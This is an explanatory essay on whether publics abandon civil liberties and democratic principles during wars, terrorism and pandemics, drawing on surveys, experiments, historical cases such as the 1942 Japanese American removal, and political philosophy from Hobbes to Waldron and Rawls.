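# Do people keep democratic principles under threat? The evidence from crises

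## What the question is and how the pessimistic argument runs

Political thinkers have long asked whether people still support the rights that democracy promises them and their neighbors when war, terrorism or disease frightens them. Polls, experiments and history now offer a good deal of evidence, but it is mixed. In the spring of 1942, a few months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, 93% of Americans told pollsters that it was right to move Japanese non-citizens away from the Pacific coast, and 59% supported moving American citizens of Japanese descent, according to the polling company YouGov (2025). In December 2024, when South Korea's president declared martial law, thousands of people left their homes at night to block soldiers from the National Assembly, according to Human Rights Watch's *In South Korea, Democracy and Human Rights Prevail* (2024).

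Pessimists treat 1942 as typical. They argue that frightened people give up their own rights and let governments strip rights from others, so nobody should count on democratic principles surviving a serious threat. Their critics think the public, institutions and norms are more resilient.

### Terms

Civil liberties are freedoms that a state promises not to restrict without a fair legal procedure, or due process. The usual examples are speech, assembly, movement, privacy and fair trial. Democratic principles include civil liberties as well as fair elections and checks on those who govern. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) used the same three components when they tested American voters. The distinction between civil liberties and democratic principles matters in a crisis because voters and judges can still end a curfew that restricts a civil liberty. If the government uses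 the curfew to postpone an election, it interferes with voters' ability to end it.

Emergency powers are those a government may use only in a declared crisis, often by suspending ordinary rights or procedures. They are a normal part of constitutional government. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) note in *State of Emergency* that nine out of ten constitutions specify who may declare an emergency, when, and what powers follow. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019, and in early May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency.

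Democratic backsliding means the gradual weakening of elections, rights or checks by an elected government. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, uses the term more broadly for any state-led weakening or removal of the institutions that sustain a democracy, including coups. She argues that open coups have become rarer since the Cold War, while elected leaders who gradually expand their own powers have become more common. People who would protest against a military coup may not notice a series of small legal changes, such as repeated amendments to a law on judicial appointments.

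Elites are the politicians, judges, senior officials, officers and party leaders whose positions let them shape policy. Claims that "the people gave up their rights" tend to leave them out. For example, President Roosevelt signed the order behind the 1942 removal of Japanese Americans before pollsters asked the public what they thought of the removal.

### The argument in six steps

A version of the pessimistic argument goes back at least to 1787, when Alexander Hamilton warned in *Federalist No. 8* that constant danger makes even nations devoted to liberty "willing to run the risk of being less free". He argued that frequent war makes standing armies necessary and strengthens the executive at the expense of the legislature. People who live among soldiers suffer repeated infringements of their rights, gradually lose their sense of those rights, and come to see the army first as their protector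 and then as their superior. They then find it very hard to resist a usurper backed by troops. Hamilton was writing about continual danger, however, and he did not think this outcome was inevitable. Britain, protected by the sea and a strong navy, had needed only a small army and had kept its liberties. He argued that a union of the American states would have the same advantage.

Ackerman (2004) made a modern version of the argument in the *Yale Law Journal* after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He feared a cycle of attacks and repressive laws in which even four or five attacks on that scale would devastate civil liberties by 2050.

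Spelled out in full, the argument has six steps, and critics have an answer to each.

1. Threat makes people more willing to give up rights. Vasilopoulos, McAvay and colleagues, in *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, found that French opposition to tracking infected people by mobile phone fell from 66% to 38% in about a month in the spring of 2020. Critics reply that shifts of this size are unusual and depend heavily on the threat. Godefroidt, in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, pooled about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found effects that were real but small, and that varied widely from one setting to another.

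2. People accept losses that fall on others, or that help their own side. Hardly anyone who answered the 1942 poll stood to lose a home. Party loyalty can do similar work without any threat at all: in Graham and Svolik's experiment only about 13% of respondents would desert their own party's candidate for violating democratic principles. The rival claim is that enough people do have political tolerance, the willingness to let people one dislikes use the same rights as everyone else, and that a minority can decide a close election. Independents and weak partisans in the same experiment did favor the more democratic candidate strongly enough to defeat the other one, whichever party he came from.

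3. Leaders can count on this. Graham and Svolik describe democracy as self-enforcing when politicians expect their own supporters to vote them out for breaking its rules. Take that expectation away, add a rally effect (a short-term rise in support for leaders during a crisis), and an ambitious president has little to fear. But governments do not always act as if they could take consent for granted. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020), in *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, studied 79 countries and found fewer declarations of emergency in election years. They suppose that governments believe emergencies to be unpopular, which is plausible, although the pattern alone does not establish the motive.

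4. Courts and legislatures give way, and the powers outlast the crisis. Lawyers know the second half of this as the ratchet effect: powers gained in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their former size. Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, examined sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found them 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, reject the ratchet. In their view nobody has identified a mechanism that would let powers rise and then stop them from falling, and the theory needs implausible assumptions about the people who consent to the powers in the first place. Bjørnskov and Voigt's results fall somewhere in between. They found that the return to the earlier state of affairs takes longer where an emergency gives the executive more extra power to grab, which is evidence of delay and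 not yet of permanence.

5. Officials and citizens carry out the orders. After the failed coup of July 2016 the Turkish government used a state of emergency to detain thousands of people without trial and to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees. Somebody had to draw up the lists, make the arrests and guard the cells. Critics of the pessimistic argument see a weakness for the ruler in that dependence, because each of those people can refuse, stall or leak, as South Korean editors did when they kept reporting in defiance of the martial law decree.

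6. The public does not reverse the loss. Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2020), in *Deterring Dictatorship*, counted 96 episodes of substantial, sustained decline in democracies between 1900 and 2019, and in only 19 of them did the country avert a breakdown of democracy. Some of the rest were still under way when the data ended, and many had causes other than an outside threat. Bermeo takes the more hopeful side: she argues that today's mix of backsliding is easier to reverse than the older kind, and that the dictatorships it produces are shorter-lived and less harsh. Reversal can also come very late. The United States did not apologize for the wartime removal, or grant its survivors compensation, until 1988.

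The argument depends on some of its six steps more than others. Either fear (step 1) or indifference to other people's losses (step 2) can give leaders their opportunity, so a pessimist could concede that most people protect their own rights and still reach the same conclusion. But the argument needs all of the last three steps, because a failure at any one of them can stop or undo the loss. A critic can therefore accept everything the psychologists say about frightened people and base the case for optimism entirely on judges who strike down decrees, soldiers who refuse to fire, or voters who remove the government four years later.

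We know less than political rhetoric suggests about how often real crises run through the whole sequence. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, points out that people often assert a causal path from terrorism to democratic decline without much theory or evidence. The essay sets out three possible routes: emergency powers, the building of a repressive state apparatus, and a populist politics hostile to democratic competition. It tentatively favors the last two, which would make the formal state of emergency less important than lawyers tend to assume.

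### Saying, voting, complying, enforcing

Those who argue that the public abandons democratic principles under threat often conflate four kinds of conduct. People can tell a pollster they would give up a right, vote for a politician who means to remove it, comply once the restriction is in force, or help enforce it on others.

Answering a poll commits people to nothing. The French respondents who dropped their objection to phone tracking did not give up any data by saying so. Polls can also overstate support for democracy. Graham and Svolik start from Robert Dahl's 1966 remark that nearly all Americans say democracy is the best form of government, then show how few will give up other things they want in order to defend it when they vote. Votes are better evidence of priorities, but each vote reflects many preferences at once. Someone who votes for a candidate with a bad record on press freedom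 may dislike that record but want the candidate's tax cut more.

Compliance is even harder to interpret. A person who stays indoors during a curfew may agree with it, fear the fine, or have had no plans to go out. The streets are empty whatever the reason, and a government can cite that as proof of consent. Enforcement involves far fewer people than compliance, but it is much more demanding because they must be willing to harm others. A measure that 70% of people oppose in a poll may still succeed if the police and the army will impose it, and 70% approval does not show that a conscript would shoot to enforce it.

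Opinions are mainly relevant to the first two steps of the argument, votes to the third and sixth, and compliance and enforcement to the fifth. Much of the best research is about opinions, because researchers can collect them cheaply and in large numbers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A single survey can mislead badly when opinion is changing, because it records what people say at one moment. A pollster who visited France only on 16 and 17 March 2020 would have reported a country firmly against phone tracking, but opposition was 46% a week later and 38% three weeks after that. Vasilopoulos and colleagues could see the change because they surveyed the same people again. Surveys are weaker evidence about causes, since frightened people may differ from calm ones in ways unrelated to the threat. Godefroidt found stronger effects of terrorism in cross-sectional studies, which compare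 different people at one point in time. This is a reason to suspect that some of the apparent effect of fear comes from other differences between frightened and calm people.

Survey experiments deal with that problem by varying the question at random. In a candidate-choice experiment, people choose between invented candidates whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choice. Graham and Svolik gave some candidates undemocratic positions and found that those candidates lost about 11.7% of their vote share. In pairings that resembled real American elections, the loss was 3.5%, so the result depends a good deal on how the candidates are paired.

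People may choose differently when the choice is real. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared several survey designs with actual behavior. The best design, in which respondents judged two immigrants side by side, came within two percentage points of the real effects on average. This result is reassuring about the method but less so about its use for crises, because judging an immigrant's profile on a questionnaire is very different from deciding, while frightened, what the police may do.

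In a natural experiment, events divide people into exposed and unexposed groups nearly at random. Montana held a special election for its U.S. House seat in 2017, and one of the two main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote, after absentee voters had sent in their ballots. Graham and Svolik could therefore compare how absentee and election-day votes shifted in each precinct. They found that voters punished the assault by crossing party lines only in moderate precincts. A terrorist attack halfway through a survey's fieldwork allows a similar comparison between people interviewed before and after it. Such studies capture real choices and feelings, but researchers can't choose the events. Something else may change in the same week, and findings from Montana in 2017 may not apply elsewhere.

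Only historical cases show the whole course of a crisis, from the first alarm to recovery or lasting loss, and researchers can't stage a coup to test whether judges will resist it. But in real crises many things happen at once, so it is hard to tell whether a court gave way because of public fear, a weak constitution or military pressure. Combining many cases in one dataset helps, but the results need careful interpretation. Lührmann and Rooney's 75% is a relative increase: if 4 in 100 democracies would have eroded without a state of emergency, 7 in 100 would erode with one. Governments also declare emergencies in countries already in trouble, so the trouble itself may explain some of that difference.

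The cases people remember are also a biased sample. In 1930 Rafael Trujillo, newly president of the Dominican Republic, used a hurricane as a pretext to impose martial law, and went on to rule for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt tell that story alongside Turkey's, and both are famous because they ended badly. The Israel Democracy Institute has similarly traced the use of emergency powers in democracies that declined, including India and Hungary. Such accounts show how a leader can exploit a crisis, but not how often this happens, because they leave out the countries that declared an emergency, used the powers and gave them back. Fame also distorts in the other direction, because the night in Seoul became known around the world, while a surveillance law that a parliament quietly renews every few years gets little attention.

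The remedy is to count abuses across all emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and judged 115 of them, about 13%, unlawful because the government had no right to declare the emergency, broke the constitution's rules during it, or kept it going past the limit. That rate of abuse is much lower than the famous cases suggest. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to act unlawfully. The 738 lawful emergencies may still have done damage, because Bjørnskov and Voigt found in their study of terrorism that declaring an emergency generally brings substantially more government repression.

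## When giving up a right is a failure and when it is a reasonable choice

The French respondents who dropped their objection to phone tracking in 2020 may have abandoned a principle or responded sensibly to an epidemic. Which they did depends on when it is reasonable to give up a right, and philosophers disagree about that. Thomas Hobbes thought people form governments to exchange liberty for safety. Later writers suspected that people would give up their freedom even without an enemy, because they find being free tiring, frightening or too difficult.

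### Hobbes's bargain

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. He argued that without a government everyone has a right to everything and nobody is safe, so reasonable people give up most of their natural liberty to a sovereign who can protect them from one another and from outsiders. But he thought a person should lay down his rights only if others do the same, and should keep as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who means to kill him, and subjects owe obedience only as long as the sovereign can protect them. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron points out in *Safety and security* that by safety Hobbes meant "a happy life so far as that is possible" and not bare survival. Even by Hobbes's standards, people make a bad bargain if it binds only some of them or doesn't protect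 them.

John Locke objected that Hobbes overlooked the danger from the sovereign. He compared people who submit to an absolute ruler for protection from their neighbors to men who avoid foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Michaelsen (2006), in *Balancing Civil Liberties Against National Security?*, notes that Locke's citizens form a government to preserve all of their "lives, liberties, and estates". A government that destroys their liberties to save their lives therefore fails at part of what it was formed to do.

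If Hobbes is right, much of what pessimists call weakness is prudence. Locke's argument implies that frightened people are still trying to be prudent, but that they consider only the threat they face and overlook the danger of giving a government too much power.

### Freedom as a burden

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, worried more about comfortable people than frightened ones. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild despotism in which the government provides for its citizens' security and pleasures, manages their affairs and covers society with a network of small, complicated rules. It keeps adults in permanent childhood, and they console themselves that they chose their own guardians. Tocqueville also wrote that war is the surest and shortest way to destroy a democratic nation's liberties. But he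 thought citizens could keep their liberties if they continued to govern themselves in townships, juries and associations.

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother a story that gives a bleak account of why people give up their freedom. Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition, and the Grand Inquisitor arrests him and tells him he was wrong to offer people a free choice between good and evil. The Inquisitor says they can't bear the responsibility and will sooner or later surrender their freedom to anyone who gives them bread and someone to obey. But he is a jailer defending his own rule, and he would hardly need a prison if people were so eager to give up their freedom. Dostoevsky, a devout Christian, wanted the rest of the novel to answer the speech, although readers often quote it as his own opinion.

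Erich Fromm, a psychoanalyst who left Germany after the Nazis came to power, turned the idea into a historical theory in *Escape from Freedom* (1941). The end of medieval society freed Europeans from fixed social positions but left them isolated and anxious. Fromm called this "freedom from" old ties and contrasted it with the "freedom to" live and work as oneself. People who have only "freedom from" look for an escape, and they may submit to a leader, try to destroy whatever seems to threaten them, or conform so completely that they stop noticing that their opinions are not their own. Fromm thought this explained the appeal of Nazism, especially to the lower middle class. Jürgen Falter's later work on German elections found Nazi voters in every class, though the middle class was overrepresented, so the theory fits the voting less well than Fromm supposed. Because Fromm blamed social conditions,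 he believed that better conditions could solve the problem.

In *Democracy's Final Act?*, the political psychologist Shawn Rosenberg makes the harsher claim that most citizens lack the mental and emotional capacities that democracy requires. He argues that the great majority of Americans, and probably of Westerners in general, think in a "linear" way, about particular people and actions linked by resemblance or simple cause and effect. Someone who thinks this way sees government as a chain of command and can't make sense of a court that blocks a president acting for the common good. Such a person can learn to recite that everyone has free speech and still deny it to people he strongly disagrees with. Rosenberg thinks democracy survived because elites controlled the main institutions and media and steered everyone else into roughly democratic behavior. The internet and the decline of traditional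 authority have weakened that control, so he expects democracy to fail unless a huge educational effort changes its citizens.

Rosenberg can cite decades of research showing that many people's political opinions fit together poorly, but this does not by itself show that they could not do better. The political theorist Carole Pateman holds that citizens look incompetent because they get so few decisions to make. Rosenberg replies that she has little evidence, but his own evidence does not rule out her explanation, because it comes from people who have lived in a system where most of them are only expected to vote every few years. His trust in elites is also hard to reconcile with the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942, since the president issued the order.

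### Institutions for people as they are

Judith Shklar, a political theorist who fled Latvia as a child, did not think highly of human nature either, but she drew the opposite conclusion about politics. Her essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) begins with the evil that everyone would avoid if they could, which she described as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself" (quoted in Kaufmann, *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*). Gambino (2018) emphasizes how much she relied on the memory of the world since 1914, when torture and modern war had again made acute fear the most common means of social control.

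Shklar was most concerned with fear of the state. She thought that people who remember what rulers do with unchecked power have the best possible reason to divide it, whereas the pessimistic argument holds that frightened people hand power to their rulers. Once power is divided, courts, elections and separate branches of government can protect people who are neither brave nor wise. But somebody has to notice when officials ignore those limits. The blog post *Judith Shklar* (2006) reproduces a passage in which she says that only "a distrustful population" can be relied on to watch out for its rights. That is a problem in a crisis, because the rally effect makes people less distrustful of their leaders when they most need to watch them.

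Other writers have more confidence in ordinary judgment. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people acquire public spirit by serving on juries and in local offices, and Pateman later extended the argument to the workplace. The Marquis de Condorcet had offered a mathematical defense in 1785, which assumes that each voter has the same probability *p* of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and that voters judge independently. If *p* is greater than one half, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 0.55, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters more than 99.9% of the time.

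Shared fear undermines both assumptions. People who have all watched the same footage of an attack do not judge independently. If panic pushes *p* below one half, Condorcet's result reverses, and a large majority is almost certain to be wrong. His theorem therefore gives more reason to trust the public before and after an emergency than at its height.

### What the image of balance hides

Politicians who propose emergency measures usually talk about striking a balance between liberty and security. Michaelsen found that both sides of the argument over counterterrorism after September 11 used this image, and Brookings' *Against a Crude Balance* observes that it "has a way of rising out of the ashes of its very rejection". Waldron objects to choosing between liberty and security before working out what is being weighed, who would lose liberty and what security would be gained, though he doesn't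 deny that people sometimes have to choose.

*Escaping Hobbes* notes that Waldron found at least four meanings of "civil liberties", and "security" may be even vaguer. People want to be safe from death and injury, but they also want to live without fear and to be sure enough of the future to make plans. The simplest definition of security, which Waldron calls the pure safety conception, covers only how unlikely people are to be killed or injured. That is too narrow, because it would count someone who survives by cowering in a sealed room as secure.

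Including fear in the definition of security creates a problem, because fear does not always match the danger. Waldron imagines that Americans in 2006 were as afraid of terrorism as would have been reasonable in Israel. If their government refused to respond, it would seem to dismiss real distress, but if it adopted measures suited to Israel, it might imprison young Muslim men to relieve other people's irrational fears. Waldron keeps fear in the definition anyway and accepts that this makes the pursuit of security morally difficult.

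Michaelsen argues that liberty and security can't logically be balanced, because each depends on the other. Waldron disagrees, and he seems right. An airport search gives up some privacy for some safety, even if liberty and security are closely related. Officials can also exploit this dependence. Philip Ruddock, then Australia's attorney-general, said in 2004 that how far Australians could go on enjoying their civil liberties depended on how effective the anti-terrorism laws were. Waldron answers that even if people need security to enjoy their rights, it would be perverse to devote everything to security and nothing to the rights themselves.

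Waldron (2010), in *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, distinguishes giving up some of your own liberty for your own safety from taking away other people's liberty for it. A driver who wears a seat belt loses a little freedom and gains a little safety, and so does a passenger who takes off his shoes at the airport. But if a passenger sees Muslim men praying before a flight, complains, and has them removed, they lose liberty and she gets whatever safety is gained. Waldron thinks this second kind of trade is much more serious, because rights are guarantees about how much other people may demand of an individual for their own benefit.

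Sometimes the victims lose their safety too. In July 2005, London police looking for terrorists shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician. Saying that "we" gave up some liberty for some security hides such cases. Waldron quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that there are only individual people with their own lives, and no social entity that sacrifices something for its own good.

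People can also give up liberty without becoming any safer. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Posner and Vermeule used an idea from economics to argue that this seldom happens. The best combinations of liberty and security that a government could achieve lie along a frontier, where more of one always means less of the other. After an attack people value security more, so a rational government moves along the frontier, giving up some liberty for more security. The argument works only if the government was already on the frontier, and Posner and Vermeule think that advanced democracies rarely miss a chance to increase security without reducing liberty.

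Macdonald (2009), in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy*, finds this too optimistic. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors left 95% of them unopened. Inspecting more would have cost money but restricted hardly anyone's civil liberties. Governments also restrict liberty when they do not need to. After September 11, the British Parliament let ministers detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial, while British suspects stayed free. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, declared the power disproportionate and discriminatory, according to LCCSA's *A (FC) & Ors v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). One of the judges, Baroness Hale, reasoned that if the country did not need to lock up its own nationals, it could not need to lock up the foreigners.

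### Rights beyond trade, and Rawls's rule

Anyone who speaks of balancing also assumes that every right can be traded for something else. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when a community refuses to compare it with ordinary goods and considers it shameful even to think about a trade. He separates taboo trade-offs, in which someone exchanges a sacred value for money or convenience, from tragic ones, in which two sacred values conflict. A leader can often turn one kind into the other by describing the choice differently. Voters who would be offended if asked to give up their privacy for lower taxes may agree to give it up to save children's lives. Surveys and experiments can test how firmly people hold such values when they are afraid.

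International law makes a few rights absolute. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Waldron quotes, lets governments suspend many rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but never the ban on torture. Waldron argues that lawmakers made some rights absolute because they foresaw that people would want to reconsider them in moments of panic and anger.

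In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a society may limit liberty only for the sake of liberty, and never for wealth or the general welfare. A restriction on everyone's liberty must strengthen the whole system of liberty they share, and a restriction that leaves some people with less liberty than others must be acceptable to those people. When a government limits freedom of conscience to protect public order, Rawls also expected it to rely on evidence and reasoning that everyone could accept.

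His rule clearly forbids a government from abolishing elections to increase economic growth. It is less clear when the goal is safety, because a minister can always say, as Ruddock did, that security protects liberty. Citizens need more specific conditions to judge that claim.

### Five conditions for a defensible trade

The arguments so far suggest five.

1. **Necessity.** No measure that takes away less liberty would work about as well. Article 4 has a similar requirement, since it allows governments to suspend rights only as far as the emergency strictly requires.
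2. **Effectiveness.** The measure reduces the danger itself and does more than calm people down. Hobbes's subjects owe nothing to a sovereign who can't protect them.
3. **Equal burden.** The people who gain the safety share the loss. Where that is impossible, officials single people out for what they have done or the risk they individually pose, and compensate those who turn out to be harmless.
4. **Time limit.** The restriction ends on a fixed date unless the legislature finds that the danger continues. Voters and legislators then get to judge it again when they are calmer.
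5. **Power to reverse.** Elections, courts, the press and the opposition can still bring it to an end. Mill argued that nobody can use his freedom to sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the very thing that entitled him to choose.

People can support a measure that fails this test without betraying their principles. A woman who backs a useless curfew because officials assured her it would work has made a factual mistake. Supporting a restriction only because it will fall on somebody else is a failure of principle, and so is helping a leader remove the means of ending it. To tell these attitudes apart, pollsters have to ask who should lose the right, for how long, and whether respondents would accept the loss themselves.

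A two-week quarantine for people exposed to a dangerous infection can meet all five conditions. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Lauer and colleagues estimated that only about 1% of those who developed symptoms would do so more than 14 days after infection, so two weeks was a reasonable limit and a much longer quarantine would have added little. If a reliable test could release people sooner, officials would have to use it to meet the necessity condition. People are quarantined because they were exposed, not because of who they are, although hourly workers lose more than salaried ones, which is a reason to pay them. Courts and elections continue during the quarantine.

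Quarantine can also fail badly. In 1900 San Francisco responded to a plague scare by sealing off Chinatown, but the boundary left out white-owned businesses. A federal court ended the quarantine, partly because confining thousands of people together was likely to spread the disease.

Detaining an **ethnic group** fails the test even if the danger is real and detention makes others safer. It fails the equal-burden condition because it punishes innocent people for their ancestry, while the people who feel safer lose nothing. In 1942 the American government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast. Yet in Hawaii, which Japan had attacked and where people of Japanese descent made up more than a third of the population, the authorities detained only about 1% of them. This is strong evidence that the mass removal was unnecessary. The detainees also had no release date,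 and as a small and unpopular minority they could do little to reverse the policy by voting.

Permanent **mass surveillance** is harder to judge because its unequal burden is not obvious at first. It monitors everyone, but the innocent people it wrongly flags also face searches, interrogations and lost jobs. Its effectiveness depends on how many innocent people it flags for each terrorist it finds. Hardin, in *Civil Liberties in an Era of Mass Terrorism*, compares the search for terrorists to cancer screening and supposes a method that wrongly flags only 5% of innocent people. In a country of 100 million people with 1,000 terrorists, even a method that caught every terrorist would also flag about five million innocent people, so only about one suspect in 5,000 would be a terrorist. If the error rate fell to 0.1%, it would still flag about 100,000 innocent people, or roughly 100 for each terrorist.

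A sufficiently accurate system might overcome that objection, but it would still have no time limit. It would also give the government a record of what judges, journalists and its opponents say and whom they meet, and these are the people who would have to lead any effort to end the surveillance. A legislature could partly address these problems by making the powers expire and keeping the records out of the government's hands, but then the surveillance would no longer be permanent in the same sense.

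### Objections the test does not settle

Danger often falls as unequally as the burden of preventing it. Colgate University's *How does a country balance its national security with civil liberties* (2022) describes a cartoon map of the Chicago area in which residents of a downtown neighborhood plead for the police to have unusual powers, while the American Civil Liberties Union denounces the idea from the suburbs. Many of the people who wanted the powers lived with the violence and would also live with the searches, so their choice looks more like accepting a restriction on themselves than imposing one on others. But the young men whom the police would stop may disagree with the older residents who asked for help, and the equal-burden condition doesn't specify how finely to divide the group.

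Torture might meet the five conditions in some cases. Suppose a prisoner knows where a bomb is hidden and will talk only under torture. One brief act might be necessary and effective, and would leave elections and courts intact. The interrogator could also say that he chose the prisoner because of the prisoner's own actions. Waldron would forbid torture in every circumstance. Mendus (2012), in *Professor Waldron Goes to Washington*, agrees with him that the silence over attempts to legitimize torture after September 11 was disgraceful, but denies that an absolute moral ban follows. She thinks that whether the law should ever permit torture and whether a person could ever be right to commit it are separate questions, which may have different answers. Anyone who believes that certain rights should never be traded has to rule those trades out before applying the conditions.

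Officials also have to judge necessity before they know the facts. A quarantine may have been reasonable when it was imposed, even if the disease turns out to be mild and the quarantine unnecessary. The conditions do not specify how much proof a government needs, and most people will ask for less when the possible disaster is greater, which gives an ambitious leader a reason to exaggerate the danger.

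Finally, some philosophers judge an action only by its total results and see no reason to insist on equal burdens. They would detain a thousand innocent people if doing so would certainly prevent a hundred thousand deaths. Nozick and Rawls reply that this treats separate people as if they were parts of one person. Even Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, though not the absolute ones. There is no agreed measure of how great the increase would have to be.

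## How fear changes what people will give up, and for how long

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that threat makes people more willing to give up rights. Researchers have tested this many times since September 11, 2001, mostly in surveys about terrorism, and again on a very large scale during the Covid-19 pandemic. On average, frightened people do give up more. How much more, and for how long, depends on the threat, on whether people trust their government, and to a surprising degree on how the pollster words the question.

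### How a threat changes opinion

Fear and anger can both threaten somebody's rights, but they push people toward different policies. Anxious people feel uncertain and try to avoid danger, while angry people have someone to blame and will take risks to punish them. Soon after September 11, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues had some Americans write about what made them afraid and others about what made them angry. The frightened group estimated a higher risk of further attacks and planned more precautions than the angry group. Godefroidt describes a similar division in later research, which links fear to support for deporting immigrants, ethnic profiling and isolationism, and anger to support for military action and far-right parties.

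Karen Stenner, a political psychologist, put more weight on personality. In *The Authoritarian Dynamic* (2005), she argued that some people have a lasting preference for sameness and obedience over diversity and individual freedom. Researchers usually measure this preference with questions about raising children, such as whether obedience or self-reliance matters more, because these don't mention politics. Stenner thought the preference has little effect until people sense that their society no longer shares the same values or that its leaders have failed. Authoritarians then become much less tolerant, while people at the other end of the scale become more tolerant.

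Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay (2011) found nearly the reverse in Americans' views on terrorism. Authoritarians supported restrictions on civil liberties whether or not they felt threatened, while less authoritarian people became more supportive when they felt threatened. Both findings may be right, because Stenner focused mainly on moral and political disagreement and Hetherington and Suhay on physical danger. But Hetherington and Suhay's result is more troubling, because it suggests that people who usually defend civil liberties may stop doing so after an attack.

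A fourth explanation is that terrorism reminds people that they will die, and that they cope by clinging to their group and its values. In an experiment published in 1989, municipal judges in Tucson set an average bail of $455 for a woman accused of prostitution if they had just answered questions about their own death, and $50 if they had not. Only 22 judges took part. By 2010 reviewers had collected 277 experiments on reminders of death, and the average effect was far larger than any Godefroidt later found for terrorism itself.

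The effect has not held up well since, and reminders of death are now the least secure of the four explanations. Researchers at 17 laboratories, in a project called Many Labs 4, tried to reproduce a classic result in which Americans who have thought about death judge a critic of their country more harshly. They tested 1,550 participants and found no such effect. Defenders of the theory replied that many of the laboratories had tested too few people. That may be so, but most of the original experiments were small too, and journals are more likely to publish a small experiment when it finds an effect.

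### Why trust in the government matters

Darren Davis and Brian Silver, political scientists at Michigan State University, surveyed 1,488 Americans by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002, after letters containing anthrax had added to the alarm. According to the university's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about another attack, but nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers if that meant limiting constitutional protections.

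Respondents' answers varied widely from one right to another. Some 92% opposed government investigation of nonviolent protesters, 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant, and 66% opposed monitoring phone calls and e-mail. Only 53% opposed detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely. Most people favored restrictions on speech and association: 60% thought schoolteachers should have no right to criticize anti-terrorism policy in class, and 71% wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organization.

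Davis and Silver (2004) analyzed the survey in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* and found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less. But people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, however threatened they felt. This makes sense, because broader powers are only worth granting if officials will use them for their stated purpose. Someone who expects officials to abuse those powers sees a second danger, as Locke did when he objected to Hobbes. Distrust may also help explain why African Americans were more reluctant than other groups to make the trade.

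Trust changes in a crisis. *Civil Liberties and Security* (Himberger, Gaylin and colleagues, 2011) reports that more than 70% of Americans thought the country was headed in the right direction right after the September 11 attacks, while 20% did ten years later. The share with hardly any confidence in the executive branch rose from 21% in 2002 to nearly half in 2011. An attack can therefore increase fear and reduce distrust at the same time, the combination most favorable to a government seeking new powers.

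Distrust returns partly along party lines. Davis and Silver interviewed a panel of Americans in three waves between 2001 and 2004 for *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*. According to a review from the Independent Institute, party had little effect on their answers in 2001 but mattered much more in the later waves, as Democrats lost trust in the government and became less willing to limit civil liberties. Republicans' views shifted similarly after their party lost the presidency. In January 2007, under George W. Bush, 51% of them thought Americans would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By the summer of 2009, under Barack Obama, 34% did, according to Heimlich (2009), in *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety*. Many of these people seem to have judged who would hold the powers as much as whether the powers were right.

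### How large the effect is

Godefroidt's meta-analysis gives the best overall estimate of how strongly terrorism is linked to political attitudes. She converted 1,733 results from 326 studies into correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship. The average was 0.126 for hostility to outgroups such as immigrants and Muslims and 0.090 for rally effects. It was 0.131 for political conservatism, a broad category that includes support for stricter security policies.

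A correlation of 0.13 is small. Suppose researchers split 200 people into two equal groups by how strongly terrorism has affected them. If the attitudes follow a bell curve, about 54 of the 100 people in the more affected group would be more conservative than the typical person, compared with 46 in the other group. Terrorism would account for less than 2% of the variation in people's attitudes (0.13 squared is about 0.017). Godefroidt converts the effect to a 0-to-100 scale on which Americans rate how warmly they feel toward a party or group. Someone who felt neutral about the Republican Party, at 50, would move to about 57.

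The average correlation was somewhat higher, at 0.164, for the attitude that matters most here, support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties. But results varied greatly with the method used. Within the broad conservative category, studies that measured how afraid or angry people felt about terrorism found a correlation of 0.178, while those that tested exposure to a specific attack found only 0.072. Some of the gap probably arises because people with conservative views already worry more about terrorism. The lower figure is a better estimate of an attack's effect on a whole population, but it understates the effect on people who were frightened because it includes many who hardly were.

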